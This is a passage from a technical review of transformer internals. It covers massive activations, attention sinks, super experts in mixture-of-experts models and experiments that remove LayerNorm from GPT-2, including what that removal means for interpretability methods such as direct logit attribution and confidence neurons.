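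All the affected dimensions share nearly the same direction $s$, so they become large together and in fixed proportions. In Llama-2-7B, the two largest values average 2,557 and −1,507.

### Which tokens trigger it

Almost any token will trigger the amplifier if it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of Llama-2-7B's 32,000 tokens in first position, and 31,887 of them developed massive activations. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed during training.

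The first token can attend only to itself, so each head gives it an attention weight of exactly 1, and the attention block reduces to the same linear map for every text. The early layers can therefore push any first token towards $s$. They push full stops and line breaks towards $s$ in a similar way, because several early heads make these tokens attend mostly to themselves whatever precedes them.

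The first token is also a convenient place to store something because, as Sun, Chen and colleagues point out, it's the only token that all the others can attend to. They also note that punctuation carries little meaning that the huge values could overwrite.

### From a huge value to a stored constant

RMSNorm reduces the huge values to a moderate size before the next block uses them, but it also erases nearly everything else about the token. The vector (1, 1, 1, 1000) has a root mean square of about 500, so the output is (0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 2.000). The token (5, −3, 2, 1000) becomes (0.010, −0.006, 0.004, 2.000). Although the first three entries of the two tokens had little in common, the normalised vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9999.

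Every later block that normalises its input this way therefore receives almost the same vector from these tokens, whatever the text. The vector acts like a stored parameter, although the architecture has no such parameter. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in Qwen3-4B in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. Once the massive activation had appeared, the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for inputs from different tasks, and it stayed stable through the middle layers.

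A constant input gives each head a constant key and a constant value. The key combines only one or two rows of the head's key matrix, so training can easily place it where most queries will match it. In Llama-2-7B, scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. Softmax turns that gap into a large difference in attention. If 100 ordinary tokens each score −4 and one special token scores 2, the special token gets 80% of the attention.

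A token that attracts attention in this way is called an attention sink. From the third layer of Llama-2-7B on, immediately after the massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the first token and the first full stop.

### What heads gain from a sink

A head that puts nearly all its attention on a sink is called dormant because it passes on little information from the rest of the text. Some of the heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues zeroed were dormant.

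*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) distinguishes two explanations of attention sinks. The first, which Bondarenko and colleagues argued for in BERT, is that a sink is a null position for heads with nothing useful to attend to. The second is that the model stores information at the sink to retrieve later. The second explanation is less plausible, at least for first tokens with massive activations, because their vectors are nearly the same for every text and so can't store much about a particular one.

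The sink's contribution isn't always negligible, though. Sun, Chen and colleagues split each attention output into the part from the sink tokens and the part from all others. The sink part was nearly identical for every token, so it acts as a constant that the head adds to the stream. *Contribution Weights* (2026) describes sinks as active suppressors. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of ordinary tokens. Setting this vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 made heads with weak outputs drift towards the typical direction of ordinary tokens. On this account, the sink cancels a small unwanted contribution that would remain if its value vector were zero.

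### Zeroing the values, or fixing them at their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. In a second test, they replaced the values with their averages over 100 texts.

| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Mean accuracy on five tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95 |
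| | set to zero | infinite | 36.75 |
| | set to average | 5.47 | 68.94 |
| Llama-2-13B | unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94 |
| | set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50 |
| | set to average | 4.88 | 71.92 |

Zeroing at most four values left the model no better than guessing, which would score about 40% on these tests. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect.

Zero and mean ablation have clearly different effects here. The trained model needs these values to be present, but it doesn't use their small differences between texts, which are about 5% of the average in Llama-2-7B. The second test fixed the values but not their location, which in Llama-2-7B still depends on where the first full stop falls in the text.

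Image models give a similar result. Some vision transformers have extra tokens called registers, which their designers expected to gather information about the whole image. Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced the register vectors in every layer with their averages over 10,000 images. This changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points in four models.

### Training models without them

If the model only needs a constant, one could supply it directly. Sun, Chen and colleagues gave every head in a small GPT-2 model a learned key $k'$ and value $v'$ that don't come from any token:

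$$\mathrm{Attention} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top\; k']}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^\top\end{bmatrix}$$

This model, trained from scratch, performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 and had no massive activations. A third model, with a learned sink token at the start of every text, still developed massive activations.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale by training 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave, on average, more than 30% of its attention to one position in the first half of a 64-token text.

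| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Heads with a sink (%) | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Normalise each block's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
| Same, but normalise the attention input only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a function that squashes each value separately | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
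| Add a gate to each head that depends on the current input | 10.1 | 6.4 | 186 |
| Add a gate to each head that ignores the input | 10.1 | 41.3 | 1,884 |
| Count the loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation shrank or removed massive activations but left the sinks. Computing the loss only at later positions reduced the number of sinks but made massive activations ten times larger. Input-dependent gates suppressed both. None of these changes worsened perplexity, so this kind of model apparently needs neither massive activations nor sinks to predict text well.

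The result for later positions is harder to interpret. The sink count uses 64-token texts, and these models received no training signal for such early positions, so some of the drop could reflect unfamiliar input. The gating result is more informative, because a gate that did not depend on the input made little difference. This suggests that sinks let a head switch off depending on the text, and that training no longer produces them once the head has another way to do so.

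Gating also works at a larger scale. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that gates placed after the attention step eliminate sinks in a dense model with 1 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion, even after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. Gating the values instead eliminated massive activations but not sinks, which is further evidence that sinks can exist without massive activations.

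DeepSeek-V4 gives its attention heads a learned sink parameter to absorb spare attention, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token can still receive a substantial share.

These training experiments are consistent with the ablations because the two test different things. Llama-2-7B depends on its massive activations because its other weights developed alongside them, and every later layer relies on the constant vector they produce. Another model can learn to do without them if its design offers an alternative, which deleting the values from a finished model doesn't provide. Even during training, forbidding large values without providing an alternative can fail, as Qiu and colleagues found when they capped the residual stream at 100.

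### Super experts

In mixture-of-experts models, massive activations come from a few experts, which *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* calls super experts. They are identified by running text through the model and recording the largest output of each expert's down-projection matrix. An expert qualifies if its largest output is in the top 0.5% of all experts, exceeds a tenth of the overall maximum, and comes from a layer where massive activations form.

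Three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B qualify, with maximum outputs of 744, 540 and 430. The next highest is 63.5, below the cut-off of 74.4. The same three experts qualified on text from other domains and after post-training.

The router sends the first token to these experts with exceptionally high scores and spreads other tokens more evenly across experts. To prune an expert, the researchers skipped it whenever the router selected it. For comparison, they skipped the same number of randomly chosen experts and averaged the results over five runs.

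| Model | Experts skipped | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | GSM8K (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | none | 8.70 | 89.6 | 77.8 |
| | 3 random | 8.71 | 89.8 | 77.8 |
| | 3 super experts | 59.86 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | none | 3.84 | 57.3 | 67.8 |
| | 1 random | 3.86 | 58.2 | 68.1 |
| | 1 super expert | 6.23 | 24.3 | 42.5 |

Skipping random experts from the same layers as the super experts was just as harmless.

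The damage was far greater when the models had to reason at length. In its thinking mode, Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 88.0% to 1.4% on a set of 500 maths problems and from 80% to zero on a 2024 maths competition. Nearly all its answers to the 500 problems became repetitive and ran to the length limit. Removing ten of DeepSeek-R1's more than 15,000 experts cut its average score on five hard tests from 75.6% to 1.8%, but raised its perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, so perplexity alone would have understated the loss.

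Skipping all three super experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B eliminated its massive activations and reduced attention to the first token by about 90% across the layers. An expert does more than produce one large value, so these results don't show that losing the massive activations caused all of the damage. But Wesel found that zeroing one weight in each of the three experts also reduces the model to gibberish, which makes that explanation much more likely.

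### One layer or several

Researchers still disagree about what triggers the amplification. Shi, Wang and colleagues argue that massive activations come from a single layer in each model. In Qwen3-4B it is layer 7, where the RMSNorm before the feed-forward block has unusually large scales in the dimensions where the first token has large values. The RMSNorm therefore magnifies that token more than the others, and the feed-forward block magnifies it again.

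This fits the quadratic account well, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues folded the normalisation scales into the weight matrices and so didn't examine them separately. But massive activations don't always arise in a single layer. Qwen2.5-7B builds them up in two feed-forward blocks, and Qwen3-30B-A3B in three layers.

Shi, Wang and colleagues also tried weakening the constant vector without removing it, by masking some of the attention inputs that have large normalisation scales. This reduced the sinks somewhat. With a tenth masked, a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B improved on all five tests in one comparison, but only by about half a point on average. This small gain suggests that the trained model can tolerate a somewhat weaker sink.

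### A single gating dimension

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, challenge the quadratic account more directly. That account depends on SiLU leaving the gate values nearly unchanged, so they compared the values before and after SiLU in six models. If the values were nearly unchanged, their cosine similarity and size ratio would both be near 1. Llama-2-7B came close, with 0.97 and 0.81, but Qwen2.5-1.5B had only 0.23 and 0.16, and QwQ-32B had 0.30 and 0.12.

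They propose that one dimension of the block's input controls everything. Write the input as $x\,e_i + \bar h$, where $x$ is the value in dimension $i$ and $\bar h$ holds the other dimensions. As $x$ grows, each gate value approaches $x$ times a weight. SiLU passes it on if it is positive and reduces it to zero if it is negative. The up values also grow in proportion to $x$, so the output approaches

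$$y \approx x^2 \sum_{j:\,W^{\text{gate}}_{ji}>0} W^{\text{gate}}_{ji}\,W^{\text{up}}_{ji}\,D_{:,j}$$

where $D_{:,j}$ is column $j$ of the down-projection matrix. If one or two columns dominate the sum, and those columns have most of their weight in a few rows, the result is a massive activation.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the controlling dimension is 894. In one example, its value was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 for the others. When Mao and colleagues fed the block random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in dimension 894, but not if it was in dimension 0 or 1742. They found a similar dimension in all six models. In Llama-2-7B, the dominant columns were 10411 and 7890, which match the two largest intermediate entries in *House of Cards*.

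The two accounts are related. Both give an output that grows with the square of the input, and a single gating dimension is the special case in which the direction $s$ lies almost entirely along one coordinate. The low similarities in the Qwen models may not matter much, because they are averages over all the gate values, whereas the quadratic formula only requires SiLU to preserve the few that feed the dominant columns.

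Where the accounts differ, an experiment by Mao and colleagues supports theirs. A pure square would give the same output for $h$ and $-h$, but the massive activations disappeared when they changed dimension 894 of the first token to −25. SiLU blocks the negative side, so the quadratic formula holds for only one sign of $h$.

The same experiment also weakens the claim that one dimension is in full control. Mao and colleagues measured how much attention the first token received in the following layer as they varied the dimension's value. It stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5, a range that includes the ordinary values of other tokens, and fell to 46% only at −7.5 and below. If the sink depended entirely on a large positive value there, setting that value to zero should have removed it. Other dimensions of the first token must contribute too. (Nor does 46% mean that half the sink survived.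 The first token can attend only to itself, and early tokens have few alternatives, so perfectly even attention in a ten-token sentence would already give it 29%.)

### Why training makes the values so large

None of this explains why training would favour such extreme numbers. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) suggests that they protect the sink token from its own popularity. During training, every token that attends to the sink sends part of its gradient back to it, so the gradients pile up there. A large root mean square counteracts this, because RMSNorm also divides the gradient passing back through it:

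$$\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}\rVert \le \frac{\max_k|\gamma_k|\;\lVert \nabla_{\mathrm{Norm}(x)}\,\mathcal{L}\rVert}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

In Llama-2-7B, the values 2,557 and −1,507 alone give the first token a root mean square of about 46, which makes its gradient about 46 times smaller than it would be at a root mean square of 1. To test the idea, the researchers trained models with a mechanism that weakens the gradient reaching the sink through its value vector. Massive activations shrank substantially, but the sinks remained. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that gated attention in Pythia-410M also reduces this gradient build-up, along with the sinks and massive activations.

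*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism*, a 2026 conference paper, proposes a purpose in the forward pass instead. It argues that sinks limit how much ordinary tokens mix with each other, while massive activations limit how much of the sink's content mixes into the other tokens. In its experiments, removing the sink token's value vector brought sinks back even with massive activations fully suppressed. Both explanations could be true, but only a forward-pass explanation can account for why zeroing massive activations breaks a trained model, because a model computes no gradients when it is only predicting text.

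McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, argue that weight decay stops the values from growing for ever. Weight decay is a standard part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Large values need large weights, so the values grow until the shrinkage outweighs the growth. They estimate that the peak size is proportional to one over the square root of the decay rate, so cutting the rate to a quarter doubles the peak. With no decay, the values never peaked during the run. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the same tendency in their 7-billion-parameter model, where turning off weight decay raised the largest value from 3,818 to 12,275.

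Weight decay therefore limits the values' size but doesn't explain why they appear. The gradient also depends less on any single value than that value's size suggests. When McClendon and colleagues zeroed individual large dimensions at the sink, they found that the gradient depended on the token's overall root mean square, to which the largest dimension contributed only about 5%. Most of their controlled tests used a model with 51 million parameters, in which many other dimensions are nearly as large as the largest. In fully trained Pythia models, a few dimensions are far larger than the rest, so the largest one's share could be much higher.

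When McClendon and colleagues zeroed the largest massive activation and resumed training, the activation returned in the same dimension. The dimension varies between training runs, however, as it does with BERT's outlier dimensions. Three versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in their random seed had no overlap among their three largest sink dimensions. In the run that the group followed closely, the three largest were settled after about 4,000 of 143,000 training steps.

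## Replacing every LayerNorm in GPT-2 with a fixed scaling

"Removing LayerNorm" can mean two different things. Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed some of LayerNorm's learned scales and biases in BERT but left the rest of the calculation unchanged. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, kept the scales and biases in GPT-2 Small but stopped the model from dividing each token's vector by that vector's own standard deviation.

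Interpretability researchers care about LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation because it is the only nonlinear step. Subtracting the mean, multiplying by a scale and adding a bias work the same way for every token, so researchers can merge them into the next linear layer. If LayerNorm multiplies an entry by 2 and the next layer multiplies it by 0.3, a single weight of 0.6 does both. The standard deviation differs from token to token, so no fixed weight can reproduce the division exactly.

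### A constant in place of the standard deviation

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each LayerNorm with

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\bar\sigma} + \beta$$

where $\bar\sigma$ is a constant, the average standard deviation over many tokens at that point in the network. This is a mean ablation of one number per token, which the group then repaired by fine-tuning.

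Unlike LayerNorm, a fixed scaling does not put tokens on the same scale. For example, the vectors (1, 2, 3, 10) and (2, 4, 6, 20) have standard deviations of about 3.5 and 7.1, and LayerNorm turns both into the same output. Subtracting the mean and dividing by a constant 5 instead gives (−0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 1.2) and (−1.2, −0.8, −0.4, 2.4), so the next block receives an input twice as large for the second token.

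Replacing all the LayerNorms at once broke the model beyond repair. Baroni and colleagues therefore replaced one, fine-tuned briefly while the loss came back down, and moved on to the next. They also split the LayerNorm before each attention block into two copies, one for the queries and keys and one for the values, because this made training more stable. GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorms, and splitting 12 of them gives 37 replacements:

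| Training step | LayerNorm replaced in GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|
| 20 to 42 | Before the feed-forward block, one layer every 2 steps |
| 44 to 66 | For queries and keys, one layer every 2 steps |
| 68 to 101 | For values, one layer every 3 steps |
| 104 | The final LayerNorm, before the output matrix |
| 105 to 300 | None (fine-tuning continues) |

Each step used about 524,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's original training data. The whole procedure used about 157 million tokens, compared with 500 million in Heimersheim's version. GPT-2 XL required 145 replacements, which took 26 hours on one GPU.

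### Keeping the vectors at similar lengths

A constant divisor works well only if most tokens have a similar standard deviation. In GPT-2 the first token doesn't fit, because its vector is often close to ten times as long as the others. Baroni and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss that pushes every token's standard deviation $\sigma_t$ towards a common value $\hat\sigma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[(\sigma_t - \hat\sigma)^2\big]$$

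They calculated $\hat\sigma$ from the current batch, excluding first tokens and end-of-text markers, whose vectors tend to be the most extreme. The penalty still applied to those tokens, so it pulled them towards the rest. They computed the penalty only at the final LayerNorm, which every token's vector passes through.

According to a forum post by the same group, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the original recipe worked on GPT-2 Small and Medium, but the gradients exploded in Large and XL. That recipe set the constants in advance and gave first tokens a separate one. Besides adding the penalty, the group recalculated each constant during training until it replaced the corresponding LayerNorm, because the standard deviations drift as the weights change. Some runs still failed, most often while the group was replacing the LayerNorms for the values, and the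 larger models needed a lot of tuning.

### Results for four sizes of GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues compared each model without LayerNorm to two controls. The first was the original GPT-2. The second kept its LayerNorms and was fine-tuned for the same number of steps with the same learning rates, but without the penalty. They measured cross-entropy loss on OpenWebText, on the Pile, which is a more varied collection of text, and on a filtered version of the Pile that leaves out sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

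| Model | Text | Original | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | OpenWebText | 3.1006 | 3.0126 | 3.0797 |
| | Pile | 2.8450 | 2.8511 | 2.8852 |
| | Pile, filtered | 2.7899 | 2.8112 | 2.8757 |
| Medium | OpenWebText | 2.8145 | 2.7390 | 2.7642 |
| | Pile | 2.5163 | 2.5752 | 2.6579 |
| | Pile, filtered | 2.5390 | 2.5724 | 2.6352 |
| Large | OpenWebText | 2.6623 | 2.6240 | 2.6384 |
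| | Pile | 2.5320 | 2.6233 | 2.7504 |
| | Pile, filtered | 2.4347 | 2.5074 | 2.5159 |
| XL | OpenWebText | 2.5567 | 2.4799 | 2.5052 |
| | Pile | 2.4436 | 2.4673 | 130.2197 |
| | Pile, filtered | 2.3739 | 2.3821 | 2.3992 |

Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 XL raised its loss on OpenWebText by an estimated 0.0253, from 2.4799 in a control fine-tuned with its LayerNorms to 2.5052 in the fine-tuned model without them. In perplexity, that is a rise from about 11.9 to 12.2. The control is a fairer baseline than the original GPT-2 XL because fine-tuning on OpenWebText makes any GPT-2 better at predicting that dataset. This is why the model without LayerNorm has a lower loss than the original, which had a loss of 2.5567.

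On the Pile, by contrast, comparing with the original model overstates the effect of removing LayerNorm, because fine-tuning on OpenWebText itself makes GPT-2 slightly worse at other text. Baroni and colleagues report a gap of 0.0812 between the original GPT-2 Large and the version without LayerNorm on the filtered Pile. Most of that gap also appears in the fine-tuned control, so removing LayerNorm accounts for only 0.0085.

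The gap to the control stayed about the same however long Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned the models, though they had expected it to close. LayerNorm therefore seems to give these models a small benefit that fine-tuning the other weights doesn't replace, at least with this procedure.

### Three passages that broke GPT-2 XL

The loss of 130.22 on the unfiltered Pile comes from three of about 10,000 passages. On nearly all the others, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm performs much like the original, and its median loss is 1.09, compared with 1.01. Each of the three passages contains a token or sequence of tokens that was absent from the fine-tuning data. In one it was a tab after a line break, and in another it was a form feed, a character that starts a new page.

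Once the failure starts, the loss on many later tokens in the passage reaches hundreds of thousands. Three passages of about 1,000 tokens each raised the average over 10.2 million tokens to 130, so their own average loss must be around 400,000. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8, so GPT-2 XL was assigning enormous scores to wrong tokens.

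This probably happens because the division is missing. LayerNorm limits the length of the vector that reaches the output matrix, which limits the scores. With a constant divisor, an unfamiliar token that produces a vector 10,000 times too long also produces scores 10,000 times too large. GPT-2 Large didn't collapse like this, but its gap to the control was also much wider on the unfiltered Pile (0.127) than on the filtered one. An average over familiar text can hide the importance of a component that mainly helps with rare inputs.

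### Direct effect and direct logit attribution

Interpretability researchers often want to know how much a single attention head contributed to a prediction. The head's direct effect is the part of its influence that doesn't pass through any later head or feed-forward block. To measure it, one subtracts the head's output $c$ from the final residual stream $r$ and recalculates the token scores, or logits, with the output matrix $W_U$:

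$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r)\,W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r-c)\,W_U$$

Direct logit attribution is a common shortcut. It keeps the standard deviation from the original run and passes the head's output through the final steps by itself:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \mathrm{LN}_{\text{cached}}(c)\,W_U$$

The two can differ a lot. Let $r$ be (4, −4, 2, −2) and let one head contribute (4, −4, 0, 0). With scales of 1 and biases of 0, LayerNorm divides $r$ by 3.16. The shortcut credits the head with (1.26, −1.26, 0, 0) before the output matrix. But subtracting the head leaves (0, 0, 2, −2), which has a standard deviation of only 1.41, so the last two entries grow from ±0.63 to ±1.41. The head's true direct effect is (1.26, −1.26, −0.78, 0.78). It wrote nothing to the last two dimensions, yet its presence more than halved them. (The same rescaling contributes to self-repair.)

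Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the direct effect of each head in GPT-2 Small on the score of the correct token, using 1,000 sequences from the filtered Pile. The average error of direct logit attribution was 49% of the average direct effect in the original model, 58% in the fine-tuned control, and exactly zero in the model without LayerNorm.

The zero follows from algebra, since the two formulas are the same when the divisor is constant. The 49% is more informative because it shows how far off a widely used method can be in an ordinary model. Even an exact direct effect, however, leaves out everything a head does by changing the input to later blocks.

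### Attribution patching does not improve

Activation patching tests whether a value inside the network matters by copying it from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checking how the answer changes. This requires a separate run for every value. Attribution patching avoids this by using gradients to estimate all the changes at once, with the same kind of linear approximation as the importance scores for heads and weights.

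Researchers had partly blamed LayerNorm for the errors in attribution patching's estimates. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which the model has to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. They patched the residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to do badly. The estimates were no better without LayerNorm, with an average improvement across layers of −0.026 (standard deviation 0.082).

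The errors must therefore come mostly from other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax in attention and the activation function in the feed-forward blocks. Using a GPT-2 without LayerNorm makes measurements of direct effects exact but does not improve gradient-based estimates.

### Confidence neurons stop working

Some neurons in GPT-2's last feed-forward block have large output weights but hardly change which token scores highest, because they write in directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. Researchers call them confidence neurons (or entropy neurons). They act through the final LayerNorm by increasing the residual stream's norm, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number and all the token scores shrink together.

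Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. Halving the scores to 2, 1 and 0 changes the probabilities to 67%, 24% and 9%. The order stays the same, but the model is less confident.

Baroni and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their output weights divided by how unevenly they affect the scores of different tokens. The same three neurons ranked highest in the original GPT-2 Medium, the fine-tuned control and the model without LayerNorm. Mean-ablating all three lowered the original model's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, by more than 3%, but changed its loss by only about 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, the ablation changed neither entropy nor loss.

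The neurons kept their distinctive weights but lost the LayerNorm that gave them an effect. Anyone who identified them from their weights alone would wrongly conclude that the model still uses them to regulate its confidence. The ablation also had less effect in the fine-tuned control than in the original model, and the group has no good explanation.

GPT-2 Medium became overconfident without LayerNorm. Its entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original model's error as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Because this comparison is with the original model, the changes may partly reflect ordinary fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL, which has figures for both controls, the model without LayerNorm had an entropy of 2.381, between the original's 2.396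 and the fine-tuned control's 2.358.

Losing the confidence neurons doesn't fully explain the higher loss, either. When Baroni and colleagues disabled the top three in the fine-tuned GPT-2 Small, its entropy fell to match that of the model without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

### The first token loses its unusual length

In the original GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer. Without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 at every depth, much like other tokens' vectors. The penalty on uneven standard deviations encourages this, but it also happened in runs without the penalty. The vector probably stays short because LayerNorm shrank the long vector before it entered each block, whereas a constant divisor would pass it on at several times the usual size.

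Attention to the first token fell much less. The share of heads that gave it at least 30% of their attention dropped from 55% to 45%. This fits the training experiments in which changes to normalisation shrank massive activations but left attention sinks in place. It also means these models differ internally from the original GPT-2 despite their similar losses. Baroni and colleagues suggest caution in using them as stand-ins for the original.

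### Removing all the LayerNorms together, but gradually

Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, showed that the one-at-a-time schedule isn't necessary. They mixed each LayerNorm with a fixed scaling and used a single gate $g$ to control the mixture in the whole model:

$$\beta + g\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + (1-g)\,c\,(x-\mu)\odot\tilde\gamma$$

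Here $c$ is a constant fitted to match LayerNorm's output, and $\tilde\gamma$ is a second set of learned scales. During fine-tuning, $g$ fell smoothly from 1 to 0 everywhere at once. On OpenWebText, the resulting models had losses within about 0.025 of Baroni and colleagues' versions at every size, some better and some worse. The GPT-2 XL model made this way had a loss of 2.6504 on the unfiltered Pile. This is worse than the control's 2.4673, but it shows that removing LayerNorm does not inevitably lead to a loss of 130.

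Kanavalau and colleagues also explain why the final LayerNorm is harder to remove than the others. With it in place, making the last vector longer doesn't change the prediction. Without it, a longer vector makes all the scores larger. If the correct token has probability $p$ and its score leads the next best by $m$, then

$$\langle \nabla_h \mathcal{L},\, h\rangle \le -(1-p)\,m$$

where $h$ is the last vector. The left side is the rate at which the loss changes as $h$ grows in proportion. With $p = 0.8$ and $m = 2$, making $h$ 1% longer lowers the loss by about 0.004 or more. Training can therefore reduce the loss on tokens the model already gets right just by enlarging the scores, and in small models trained without the final normalisation the scores did grow rapidly. A penalty that held the vector's scale to a fixed target largely prevented this. The penalty that Baroni and colleagues used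 has a target that can drift with the batch, which might be part of the reason for their models' overconfidence.

### From "transformers" to "small transformers"

Baroni and colleagues narrowed their claim over time. In July 2025 they concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In a workshop version that September, they claimed only that it isn't essential for comparable performance. The paper appeared at ICLR in April 2026 as *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and its conclusion was limited to the GPT-2 models. In their slides, they list as an open question whether the method works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia.

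The narrower title fits the evidence better. GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, and GPT-2's feed-forward blocks are ungated, unlike those in newer models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) removed all 25 LayerNorms from another model of GPT-2 Small's size, in which simpler functions had replaced the attention softmax and the usual activation function. The loss on OpenWebText rose by only 0.0087. However, the comparison was with the model before the 5,000 additional training steps used in the removal, so the increase due to removing the LayerNorms could be larger.

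Somani then used the model without LayerNorm for a proof that normalisation would have made difficult. Somani replaced some attention heads with short programs and used a mathematical solver to prove that a small circuit chose the right closing quotation mark on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set. The proof covers this modified circuit, not the original model.

The closest test on a current design was less successful. In *DaMN*, Ryabykin, Zhelavskaya and colleagues tried to replace the 56 RMSNorms of Qwen2.5-1.5B with a fixed scale and shift for each dimension. They managed it for the 28 before attention blocks, but removing the 28 before feed-forward blocks made training diverge or seriously hurt performance. Even with only the pre-attention norms replaced, MMLU accuracy fell from 58.1% to 54.2%, and in a version fine-tuned on maths, GSM8K accuracy fell from 72.3% to 67.6%. Scores on HellaSwag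 and the ARC science questions changed by less than a point.

Ryabykin and colleagues had more success with image models. SRFormer, a transformer that sharpens low-resolution pictures, scored 29.12 decibels with normalisation and 29.09 without it on one test of fourfold enlargement. They also removed 30 of the 45 normalisation steps from a language model of GPT-2 Small's size, and its loss fell from 3.29 to 3.22. Extra training probably explains this improvement, because training the unmodified model for longer lowered its loss to 3.145.

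### Training without normalisation from the start

Models can also do without normalisation from the beginning of training, if something else keeps extreme values in check. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced every normalisation step with Dynamic Tanh:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

The number $\alpha$ is learned, and tanh maps each entry separately to a value between −1 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an entry of 1 becomes 0.46, while entries of 10 and 1,000 both become almost exactly 1. Unlike LayerNorm, the function doesn't calculate anything from the whole vector. Zhu and colleagues found that models with Dynamic Tanh matched ordinary ones on a range of image and language tasks, which agrees with the similar test by Sun, Canziani and colleagues. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026)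 searched for better functions of the same type and found one that beat LayerNorm on image and DNA tasks.

Unlike the fixed scaling in the GPT-2 experiments, Dynamic Tanh is nonlinear, so it shows that a transformer doesn't need to measure each vector's scale, but not that one can be trained with a fixed scaling alone. Kanavalau and colleagues came closer to showing that with models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories. They removed all normalisation from these models during pretraining, and the final loss was 0.8% to 1.8% higher than that of ordinary models.

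Dynamic Tanh doesn't always work as well as normalisation, either. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) trained GPT-2-style models with it on different amounts of text. With 64 million parameters and 1 million tokens, it lowered the loss on new text by 27%, apparently because squashing made it harder for the model to memorise its training data. It raised the loss by 19% with 118 million tokens, and by 28% in a model with 3.78 billion parameters. These runs show that the replacement can slow learning. They don't contradict the results of Zhu and colleagues, because they lasted only 5,000 steps and used fewer than 2 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 in efficient full-scale training.

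In small Llama-style models, two of Verma's six runs with Dynamic Tanh failed to learn at all. Verma traced the failures to the gated feed-forward blocks, because all three runs with modified gating succeeded. Gating might also explain the trouble with Qwen2.5. As with massive activations, the output of a gated block can grow with the square of its input, while in GPT-2's ungated blocks it grows only roughly in proportion. RMSNorm limits the input's length, but a fixed scaling doesn't. Gating can't always prevent the replacement from working, because the story models of Kanavalau and colleagues also had gated blocks, though those models had at most 30 million parameters and 8 layers. Repeating the Qwen2.5 experiment on a model of the same size with ungated blocks would test this explanation.

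## Self-repair: when ablation understates what a component does

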